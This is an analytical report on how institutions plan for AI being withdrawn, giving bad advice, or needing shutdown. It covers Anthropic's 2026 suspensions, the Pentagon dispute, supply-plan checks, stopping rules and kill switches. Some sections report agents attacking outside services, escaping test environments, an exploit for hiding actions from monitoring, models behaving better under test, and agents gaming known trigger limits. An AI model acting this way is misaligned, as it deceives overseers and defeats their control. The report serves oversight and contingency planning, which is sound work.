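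In voluntary guidance published on 3 December 2025, CISA and its partners recommend that any process using AI have a fallback to manual control or conventional automation. They first ask utilities to consider whether an established technology would do the job. In their worked example, which is fairly safe, a fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days in advance and cut downtime by 25%. The main risk is replacing parts too early.

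The agencies then advise utilities to negotiate for control before they buy. They say a utility should ask vendors what AI their products contain, whether the products can run on site without a constant connection, and under what conditions staff can disable the AI features. They also recommend sending data out of the control network for the AI to analyse, instead of giving the AI permanent access to that network. This is probably the most useful recommendation for containment, because an AI system that receives only exported data cannot send commands to a pump, though it can still give bad advice.

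Where AI controls equipment, the agencies want a person involved in important decisions and a threshold below which the utility returns to a non-AI system. Staff should record the AI's actions under its own identity so that investigators can tell them apart from those of a person or another machine. The agencies also say that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

CISA and its partners ask utilities to include instructions for bypassing or replacing a failed AI in their existing emergency procedures. Operators should keep their manual skills and learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound of a machine. WaterISAC, the water sector's security information centre, shared the guidance the next day in *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025), though its analysts emphasised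 attacks on control systems rather than failures of the AI itself.

The advice about human involvement is the hardest to apply. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Requiring a person to approve every adjustment would make the AI much slower, but a person who only watched might intervene too late. AWS's customers, for example, lost the database's address at once. It seems best to put automatic limits on fast actions and reserve human approval for slower ones, such as draining a reservoir. The agencies recommend both safety thresholds and human intervention, but leave each utility to decide where one should replace the other.

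They also set no standard for how often staff should practise manual control or how many people it requires. A water company could write an excellent manual procedure, leave it untested for five years and still believe it was following the guidance. A fallback to conventional automation needs similar attention, because the AWS outage began in that kind of software.

### Predictions of national shutdowns

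Failures clearly can spread through networks faster than people can stop them. Some consultancies go further and predict that AI will shut down a whole country's infrastructure within a few years. These predictions are opinions, and there is much less evidence that AI will start a failure on a national scale, let alone by a particular date.

*AWS delivers outage post mortem* (2025), a commentary by the analyst firm Constellation Research, argues that automation caused the AWS outage and made recovery harder, and asks what will happen when AI agents amplify problems in the same way. Its account of automation's role is fair, since automatic failover did remove working capacity. But the outage supports concern about AI agents only by analogy. It was also mostly confined to one region, and engineers restored most services within 15 hours.

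Thapa and colleagues give a more detailed scenario for a power grid. An attacker tampers with a document that a grid operator's AI assistant consults, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. A tired operator under time pressure accepts it. Other tools reuse the wrong information, which increases the strain on neighbouring systems and delays the repair. Each step is believable, but the scenario is hypothetical, requires several safeguards to fail together, and doesn't show how likely a national blackout is.

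The lack of a known AI-caused shutdown is only weak reassurance, because utilities may have given AI too little direct control to cause one. Forecasts would be better supported by data on how many utilities let AI operate equipment, how often staff had to override it, and whether several companies used the same model. A shared model making switching decisions for several grids would be much more alarming than another cloud outage.

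## Planning and administration: when a model is withdrawn or its advice cannot be trusted

An institution can lose a working AI system if a government orders the provider to withdraw it. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, having earlier told its own agencies to stop using all of the company's products. Neither order was a response to a model resisting instruction. Planners face a harder problem when a model remains available and keeps producing plans that are plausible but wrong.

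### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity. At 5.21 pm Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received an export control order to suspend access by all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for all customers.

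Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An order aimed at some users therefore cut off all of them, including Americans. A briefing from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they now need controls on the nationality of their AI users. Such controls might help a customer argue for keeping its access, but only if the provider could act on proof of its users' nationality within hours.

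The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same code, though the company had an interest in that result. Whichever side was right, customers could not have predicted the order, because the order had nothing to do with how well the model did their work.

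On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

There is little evidence of how customers coped. Anthropic apologised for the disruption, but its two announcements do not name any public body or firm that had to change how it worked. Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* lists launch partners including Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, apparently for Project Glasswing, but the list does not show that any of them had moved important work to Mythos 5 by 12 June.

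Few could have done so, since the models had been out for only three days, from Tuesday to Friday. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", but an office cannot rebuild its procedures or lose its planners in that time. All of Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, also remained available as substitutes, as did rival products such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The episode therefore shows how a withdrawal happens but provides very little evidence about dependence.

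A provider may be unable to give any notice or say when service will return. A rival's newest model may not be available either. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A customer with contracts at both companies could have found its main system and its backup restricted by the same government. Separate hardware would not prevent this common-mode failure.

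Anthropic also restored the model with a new filter, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. An office that had tested Fable 5 before the suspension would have needed to test it again.

### The order to stop using Anthropic

Switching to an older Claude model was enough to get through the June suspension, but it would not have helped federal agencies in February, when President Trump told them to stop using all of Anthropic's technology.

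The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the best account of that withdrawal. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to spread AI across the department. That autumn it asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree.

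The government then issued a series of orders:

| Date | Order | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology | None, but six months for agencies "like the Department of War" |
| 27 February | Hegseth bars military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic | None; Anthropic must serve the department for up to six months |
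| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk, excluding it from procurements for national security systems | None |
| 5 March | The department's chief information officer orders staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks | 180 days |

Civilian agencies moved quickly. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform the same day, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. The nuclear security agency told its teams to pause work that used the company's models. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, then told employees on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". It would have been better to identify these before announcing the cut-off, which is the purpose of exit planning.

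In court, the Justice Department described a narrower ban than Hegseth had announced. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department said contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Department of War. They could also use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Department of War separately told them not to. A contractor who had followed Hegseth's post literally would have given up far more than the government later said it required.

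### How much the military depended on Claude

Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) says that Claude was "reportedly" the Department of War's most widely used frontier model and the only one on its classified systems. Anthropic made this hedged claim as the plaintiff in the lawsuit. In an order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), appeal judges accepted that the department had used Claude in connection with various military operations.

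The six-month allowance is probably better evidence. Trump and Hegseth had just accused the company of endangering American troops, but they still wanted to keep using its product, evidently because they thought the military could not stop at once. But Claude may have been widely used and still fairly easy to replace. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and one of the company's partners switched to a competing model to serve a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. None of this shows how well military planners could work without any such model.

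Contractors' trade associations told the court that Anthropic-assisted work was embedded in what contractors sold to the government, and that contractors had no clear guidance on what to do about it. Removing a model from a network leaves behind the software and plans it helped to write. If the model was removed because nobody could trust it, somebody has to review that work too.

### The lawsuits and the current position

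Two courts considered the dispute because the government had relied on two different supply-chain laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the orders on 26 March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising the government and had not first given the company a proper chance to respond. Her ruling does not require the department to use Claude, and agencies may still end their contracts lawfully.

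The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law. In April it refused to suspend the designation during what it called an active military conflict, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The department may therefore keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their defence work, but the ruling does not bar other agencies from using it.

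Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

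It is unclear how much of Claude the department has removed. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic in March and began the removal, but the government's lawyers argued in the California case that the company's federal contracts had not yet been terminated. Meanwhile, according to April news reports cited by Judge Lin, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model.

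### The fear of hidden changes

The department's case against Anthropic rested on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases. The second warning is a version of the harder planning problem, in which the system keeps working but its advice serves someone else's aims.

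The evidence in the California case mostly contradicted him. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to the department, it cannot access, change or shut down the model, or see what staff ask it. The delivered model does not change by itself. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The government's lawyers still raised a narrower fear, that Anthropic might secretly alter a new model before delivery to reflect the company's own moral judgments. Judge Lin found no articulable basis for expecting sabotage. The appeals court majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic might design Claude to block authorised work, since the company admits to building restrictions into the model.

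Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, sides with the department. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of something mission-critical. This is a good reason to choose another vendor but a weaker reason to expect hidden changes, because Anthropic had stated its two restrictions openly in its contract terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a similar point in her dissent, writing that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

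Planners need different precautions for open refusals and for hidden changes in a model's answers. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Staff could see the refusals, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. If the model had answered every request but slanted the answers, staff would not have known there was a problem to report.

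Testing before deployment is the obvious defence. The department and its cloud providers give each new Claude model prompts that resemble real work, then compare its answers with those of people and other models. This should catch frequent faults, but it could easily miss a fault that appears only in an unusual month, or a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. METR warned about the latter in its review of Opus 4.6. A model that never changes can also become wrong because the world has changed. For example, it may keep sending supplies through a port that closed after its training ended. An institution therefore has to check the plans themselves, even if it changes provider.

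### Checking one supply plan

Suppose the logistics office asks its AI system to draft the annual supply plan. The plan has 1,000 lines, each of which orders one type of stock for one depot. It has two faults:

- Twenty lines contain isolated mistakes. One orders ten times too much fuel, for example, and another sends winter tyres to the coast.
- Every order for reserve stock is 4% too low. The office rates the system on cost, and the system has learned that thin reserves lower the cost. Nobody set it the aim of running down the reserves.

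The plan adds up, stays within budget and comes with sensible explanations. The office can check it in three ways.

A planner could check 50 lines chosen at random. If the planner recognises every mistake, the chance of finding at least one of the 20 bad lines is about 64%. That falls to about 40% if the planner recognises only half of the mistakes in the sample, and to 23% if the planner recognises them all but the plan contains only five. Finding one bad line is mainly a reason to look further, since the other 19 are probably still there. The planner should also check the largest orders separately, because a random sample will usually miss any particular line.

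The planner will not find the thin reserves by reading the lines. Two good planners might easily differ by 10% on how much a depot should hold, so a figure that is 4% low looks fine, and the planner could read and approve all 1,000 lines.

The planner's time is better spent working out the quantities for 50 reserve orders without first seeing the system's figures. Each estimate may be wrong by 10% or so, but the errors partly cancel out. If they are independent, with a standard deviation of 10%, their average has a standard error of about 10 ÷ √50, or 1.4%. A 4% shortfall in the system's figures is nearly three times that, so the office would probably notice it. The method fails if the planner also tends to order too little, or looks at the system's answer first and adjusts it slightly.

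Comparing a plan with past ones takes less work, because software can check every line in minutes. It would catch the tenfold fuel order, but it would also flag legitimate changes, such as a new depot. In a real emergency it might flag half the plan when staff had least time to review it.

Slow changes are harder to catch this way. Suppose the office investigates any total that moves by more than 5% from the previous year, and the system cuts the reserves by 4% every year. No plan would trigger an investigation, but after five years the reserves would be 18% lower. If the office instead compared each plan with the last one written by people, it would investigate in the second year, when the total cut reached nearly 8%. The office needs to keep that old plan and adjust it for known changes, because an archive written entirely by the system can show only whether its plans are consistent with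 each other.

### Why a second model may agree with the first

The office could also have a second model draft the same plan, and staff could then investigate every line where the two versions differ. This covers the whole plan and needs little staff time. How well it works depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

Suppose each model gets 20 of the 1,000 lines wrong. In the first case below, the mistakes are unrelated, so the models rarely get the same line wrong. In the second, they share 12 identical mistakes.

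| Result | Unrelated mistakes | 12 shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Lines on which the models disagree | About 39 | 16 |
| First model's mistakes that the comparison flags | Nearly all 20 | 8 |
| First model's mistakes that pass unnoticed | Fewer than 1 on average | 12 |
| Agreement between the models | 96.1% | 98.4% |

The models agree more often in the second case, although the check is much worse. A manager who treated agreement as a sign of quality would choose the wrong pair, and might be pleased with it because staff would have fewer disagreements to investigate.

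Two models can make the same mistakes even when they aren't built on the same underlying model, because they may have learned from much of the same text or from similar ratings of what counts as a good answer. If developers train both to keep costs low, both may cut the reserves, and comparing their advice won't reveal the mistake.

Adding a third model does not necessarily help. If two models make the same mistake and the third is right, a majority vote will reject the correct answer. Staff should investigate any disagreement instead of counting votes.

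Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence on correlated failures in deployed systems, so the office should measure for itself how often the second model repeats the first model's mistakes. It could collect 40 lines that the first model got wrong in earlier years and have the second model plan them using only the data available at the time. If the second model makes the same mistake on 24 of them, the office should expect it to miss roughly 60% of similar mistakes. The estimate would probably be too optimistic, because the 40 lines include only mistakes that somebody eventually discovered.

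The second model should use a separate source of stock data and draft its own plan before it sees the first one. If staff only ask it whether the existing plan looks reasonable, it may miss errors, because that plan was written to look reasonable. For some stock lines, a simple formula would be a better check than another model. Multiplying last year's consumption by the expected change in demand gives a crude forecast, but one free of a language model's tendencies.

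### Looking for aims that nobody set

These checks can show that a plan is skewed but not why. The office can learn more by changing one detail that should not affect the plan, for example by swapping two suppliers' names but not their prices or delivery times. If the orders follow the name, something other than price and delivery is influencing the system. Staff should repeat the test several times, because many models give slightly different answers each time they are asked the same question.

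A test like this detects only the influences that somebody thought to test. Staff who suspect favouritism towards a supplier will swap the suppliers and may never think about the reserves. So the office also needs to compare the plan with what happens. If depots keep running out of stock that should have lasted until spring under the plan, the plan is wrong regardless of the name test's result. This comparison reveals errors only after a delay, which could be very long for reserves that matter only in an emergency.

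The office can limit the damage from a bad plan in the meantime by approving it in instalments. If it commits to only three months of a year's orders at a time, it can correct the remaining nine months when the first results arrive. The office would lose some bulk discounts, and a supplier with a long production time might not accept the arrangement. Instalments would not help with decisions that staff cannot reverse, such as selling a warehouse, so a planner should work through those by hand before anyone signs.

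## Deciding to switch a system off

Approving a plan in stages limits the damage from bad advice, but if the advice stays bad, the office has to decide whether to keep using the system. Switching off an agent that carries out its own decisions is more urgent, and usually more disruptive because the agent's work stops too. Managers often have to decide before they know the cause of the problem, or even whether anything is wrong.

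### A rule for stopping

A simple rule compares the expected cost of each choice. Let p be the chance of serious harm if the system continues, L the loss from that harm, q the chance that stopping works, and C the cost of stopping. If the office lets the system run, its expected loss is p × L. If it stops the system, it pays C for certain and still risks the harm in case the stop fails, which adds p × (1 − q) × L. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

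p × q × L > C

The office should stop once p exceeds C ÷ (q × L). Suppose that wrong deliveries would cost the logistics office £400,000. These illustrative figures are in thousands of pounds:

| Situation | L | C | q | Stop when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planners can take over at once | 400 | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| The planners have left, so deliveries halt | 400 | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| The planners have left, and the order has only an even chance of reaching every helper agent | 400 | 200 | 0.5 | 100% |

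The agent is equally dangerous in every row, but once the planners have left, the probability of harm must be ten times as high to justify stopping it. In the last row, the office would gain nothing by stopping it even if harm were certain. The office can lower this threshold in advance by keeping planners in practice, which reduces C, or by testing that a suspension reaches every account, which raises q.

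A partial stop has its own threshold. Freezing new changes while existing deliveries continue might cost £10,000 and prevent the harm 80% of the time, so it would be worth doing if the chance of harm were above about 3%. At 10%, an office without planners should freeze changes but not shut the agent down.

Nobody in the office will know p precisely, but the rule still shows how certain they need to be. If the threshold is 5%, staff should stop the agent on the first credible report and investigate afterwards, whereas at 50% they will probably spend the first hours arguing about whether the report is right.

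### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats stopping as a single decision, but managers can also wait. An hour's delay may bring better evidence, and it may also let some of the harm happen. If the office has already lost half of the £400,000, stopping can save only the other half, and the threshold in the first row rises from 5% to 10%. Delay can therefore strengthen the case for carrying on. It also lowers q if the agent is passing work to more accounts in the meantime.

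The rule also counts every loss as money, whether or not anyone can undo it. If a patient could die because medicine went to the wrong depot, and the office could restart the agent the next day, it makes sense to stop the agent at a lower probability than the formula gives. Caution about stopping makes sense for the same reason if the stop could itself kill someone, for example by cutting off a hospital's supplies.

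Finally, the rule adds up costs regardless of who bears them. If depots and hauliers would bear £300,000 of the loss, an office that counted only its own £100,000 would wait until p reached 20% instead of 5%. Its manager may wait even longer, because stopping the agent brings complaints the same afternoon and preventing harm earns no thanks.

### Why the Post Office kept relying on Horizon

Horizon, the accounting software used in British post offices, is an extreme example of an institution deciding whether to keep using a system while other people bore the losses. Horizon is conventional software, not AI, and it was faulty rather than unpredictable. The Post Office began introducing it in 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. It also prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft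 or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

Sub-postmasters doubted the Horizon software almost from the start. Alan Bates, who later led their campaign, disputed his shortfalls and lost his contract in 2003. Staff on the Post Office's helpline told many callers that nobody else had the problem, so people with the same complaint did not know about one another. The magazine *Computer Weekly* published seven of their cases in 2009. Engineers at Fujitsu, Horizon's supplier, also knew of bugs that could alter a branch's accounts.

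The Post Office and the courts trusted the software. Under English law, courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. Sub-postmasters had little chance of producing that evidence because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the detailed records.

The Post Office also had reasons not to investigate Horizon too closely. An internal report of August 2010 warned that if it appeared to doubt its own system, it would have to halt its prosecutions and face questions about earlier convictions. In terms of the stopping rule, every conviction made admitting a fault more damaging to the Post Office. In 2012 it did appoint outside investigators, Second Sight, who reported a year later that defects had affected 76 branches. The Post Office ended their work in 2015 and went on defending Horizon until December 2019, when the High Court ruled that bugs had caused shortfalls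 in branch accounts.

Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. He found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors. The Post Office had nevertheless maintained that the system's data was always accurate.

Dependence explains little of this delay. Branches could not have traded without Horizon, and they were still using a version of it more than five years after the High Court's ruling. But the Post Office could have kept the system running and stopped treating its figures as proof of theft. An institution that considers only whether to switch a system on or off can overlook the less disruptive option of ending one use of it.

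One scandal can't show how often institutions wait too long, since those that stop in time rarely face a public inquiry. Still, the logistics office could take two simple precautions. Someone who had no part in buying the agent could collect every depot's complaints in one place, and the office could decide beforehand how many similar complaints would lead it to suspend the agent.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

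The Post Office relied on its system until somebody proved it wrong. In August 2026 OpenAI adopted nearly the opposite rule for its own models. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They don't have to estimate p, because uncertainty is enough to justify a pause.

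OpenAI announced this rule after its agents attacked Hugging Face and, according to Fortune (2026), four other services. It had stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each type of work before resuming it. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful actions, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that this run restarted on 28 August under new security requirements, while some smaller experiments stayed on hold.

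OpenAI acknowledges that these measures came at "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the model activity it covers. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI also says that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That claim comes from a test run after the breach.

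An incident on 20 September tested the new procedures. An agent in training reached an outside chatbot, and the monitoring system detected this about 15 minutes later. A person began to review the alert three minutes after that. But staff stopped the run only after about two and a half hours, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. If the 30-minute rule applied to the alert, they missed the deadline by roughly two hours. OpenAI has since revised its procedures for intervening.

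OpenAI then paused training of its latest models again. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dates the decision to Friday 25 September, hours after the company disclosed several incidents involving federal websites. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted eleven days and ended on 1 October, which would mean it began on the day of the chatbot incident. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own research environments. The agents escaped from isolated test areas and reached the live internet, and the company fixed the weaknesses they had found.

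OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to restart training. Its condition was that it be "confident" in additional safeguards, which is hard for anyone else to check. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed with internet access barred. In a pilot review earlier that year, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

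Competition makes stopping more expensive for a developer, because a company that pauses loses ground to its rivals. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when they took different positions on pausing. Anthropic maintained that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. In February it had withdrawn a commitment to pause if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A developer will naturally include the loss of ground to rivals in C, though much of that loss is a gain for somebody else and not a cost to society.

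Both pauses applied to training and internal use, so customers could presumably keep using the products they had. OpenAI has shown that it will delay its own research at considerable expense, but the pauses are much weaker evidence that a developer would withdraw a system that hospitals or ministries already depended on.

### Circuit breakers and authorised escalation

OpenAI says it aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove even the 30 minutes. Gruetzemacher's framework for loss-of-control incidents can be used to decide when a shutdown should be automatic. In accidental incidents, where systems interact too fast or too closely for people to intervene, the framework's circuit breakers trip without human approval, and staff can reset them quickly.

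For adversarial incidents, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control, Gruetzemacher recommends a series of increasingly severe measures, each authorised at a higher level. The idea comes from nuclear strategy. Every measure stays in force until people have verified that the threat is gone. Lifting the measures quickly would be dangerous, because a system that adapts could wait for that to happen.

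The framework sorts both kinds of response into three classes:

| Class | Limit of the response | Accidental incident | Adversarial incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local measures, up to one facility | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI tools that counter the rogue system |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks, controls on computing | Network shutdowns, denial of computing, international response |
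| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of infrastructure | Coordinated shutdowns across countries | Shutdown of power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

The logistics office would need only Class 0. The people who contained the agent incidents of 2026 also needed only Class 0, and most of them simply ended the runs or closed the affected environments.

Gruetzemacher proposes that a Class 1 or Class 2 response is warranted when the incident's damage is about as large as the damage the response would do. This matches the stopping rule if the harm is certain to happen and the response is certain to work (p and q both equal 1). In practice, officials may be unsure of either. If they give each an even chance, the harm must be more than four times as large as the damage from the response. For a measure such as cutting a country's power, the difference between these two thresholds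 is very large.

False alarms are a further problem at this level. The framework lists international shutdowns among its circuit breakers, but Gruetzemacher warns that automatic triggers generally suit Class 2 badly because a mistaken shutdown would be so destructive. The exception is an extreme case in which people can no longer respond. Gruetzemacher also wants a compromised circuit breaker to disconnect the system by default. That default is sensible for one software agent, but dangerous for a power grid or a fleet of cars that would all stop in the road.

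The framework's greatest practical weakness is that it requires responders to know whether they face an accident or an adversary. Gruetzemacher explicitly leaves detection and verification for later work. An institution will rarely know within the hour, so the distinction matters mainly when someone wants to reset the circuit breaker. Until staff establish that the incident was accidental, a senior person should have to approve any restart, and the system should run in the limited "safe mode" that Gruetzemacher recommends for diagnosis.

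### Stock-market halts and reactor shutdowns

Gruetzemacher cites stock-market halts and the emergency shutdown of nuclear reactors as models for AI circuit breakers. US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. If it reaches 20%, they close for the day. They used the 7% halt four times in March 2020. A short halt gives traders time to find out what has happened, and the exchange can reopen without repairing anything.

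Badly chosen triggers can make a panic worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market reached both limits within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the scheme that night. Many analysts thought investors had rushed to sell before the second limit stopped trading. An AI agent might also adapt to a known limit, without any hostile intent. If the logistics office froze all changes after fifty redirected shipments in an hour, an agent rewarded for finishing its work could learn to keep to forty-nine an hour.

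A reactor's emergency shutdown, or scram, drops rods into the core to absorb neutrons and end the chain reaction. In a common US design, one trigger is a neutron level equivalent to about 109% of full power, and others depend on pressure, temperature and the flow of coolant. Electromagnets hold up the rods, so if the electricity fails, the rods fall. The protection system typically has four sensors for a measurement and shuts the reactor down when two of them read past the limit. If each sensor gave a false alarm 1% of the time, two or more of the four would do so together only about 0.06% of the time. The system can also still shut the reactor down if two sensors are dead. Both benefits depend on the sensors failing independently.

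The logistics office could copy this arrangement fairly cheaply by suspending the agent automatically when any two of the office's four records (account service, stock database, gate log and depot counts) showed unauthorised changes. The records would have to be separate, since four displays of the same database would count as one sensor.

Reactors also show that an emergency can continue after a successful stop. Immediately after an emergency shutdown, the fuel still gives off around 6% of the heat it produces at full power, and operators have to keep cooling it. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down as designed when the earthquake struck, but three melted down after the tsunami disabled their cooling. Similarly, when an office stops an agent, someone must take over the work it was doing.

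The comparison with AI is weakest on measurement. A share index and a neutron level are agreed quantities, closely related to the danger. An office can count the changes an agent makes in an hour, but most harm from bad advice has nothing to do with speed. The supply plan that cut reserves by 4% a year would never exceed a limit on that count. Exchanges and reactor operators also control the whole process they are stopping, whereas an office may not know every account its agent uses. Circuit breakers therefore work much better for fast, countable actions that pass through one gateway, such as payments or changes to network records, than for planning.

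### What a kill switch can reach

A decision to switch off an AI system only works if the institution can carry it out, and many have never checked that they can. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals in which 79% had no tested means of shutting down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks, which published the survey, sells data-security software, so it benefits from worrying results.

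The options range from one request to a whole power grid:

| What the switch cuts off | What may keep running | Harm from using it |
|---|---|---|
| One request or session | The agent's other sessions and queued jobs | Very little |
| The agent's passwords and permissions | Accounts that nobody has listed | The agent's work stops |
| The provider's model | Other models, and downloaded copies of this one | Every customer loses the model |
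| A data centre | Systems running elsewhere | Unrelated services stop too |
| Networks | Machines that can work offline | Communications, payments and supply chains fail |
| Electricity | Machines with batteries or generators | Medical care, food and water supplies are at risk |

Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product for the first two levels. According to Axios, its "Agent Kill Switch" can halt a request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account, and it blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company claims this works even if the agent tries to evade it. That should be true for every service that checks those credentials, but not for one that an employee connected to the agent another way.

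A provider's safeguards can also stop a system without the customer's agreement. OpenAI warns that its monitor for Astra may occasionally stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks. In ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, the user may be able to review the paused action, but through the API the task stops without that option. The logistics office would probably connect its agent through the API, so it needs an alert for these stops as well as its own off switch.

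A system is harder to switch off when it has copies, though for most offices the relevant copies are helper agents and scheduled jobs. To copy the model itself, an agent would need its weights (the numbers produced by training) and hardware that can run them. A customer who rents a model does not hold the weights, and the provider can cut off access centrally. When a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, no provider can recall them, and each operator has to switch off their own copy.

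*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) is a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches catastrophic risks from AI. It describes shutting down a rogue system as relatively straightforward if the system is confined to data centres. If copies were running on many personal computers, finding them could be effectively impossible, and it is unclear whether anyone could shut the system down. The paper suggests research into last resorts for this case: switching off parts of the grid, electromagnetic weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, and cyber weapons.

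In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, proposed building the switch into hardware, using AI chips that would stop working without a valid licence. According to Axios, versions of this technology exist but would need stronger protection against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Barnett and colleagues rate controls at data centres as technically ready, but say that important parts of hardware controls like these don't yet have working prototypes. Neither assessment describes something an institution could rely on now. Whoever issued the licences would also have the power to disable the chips at every institution that used them.

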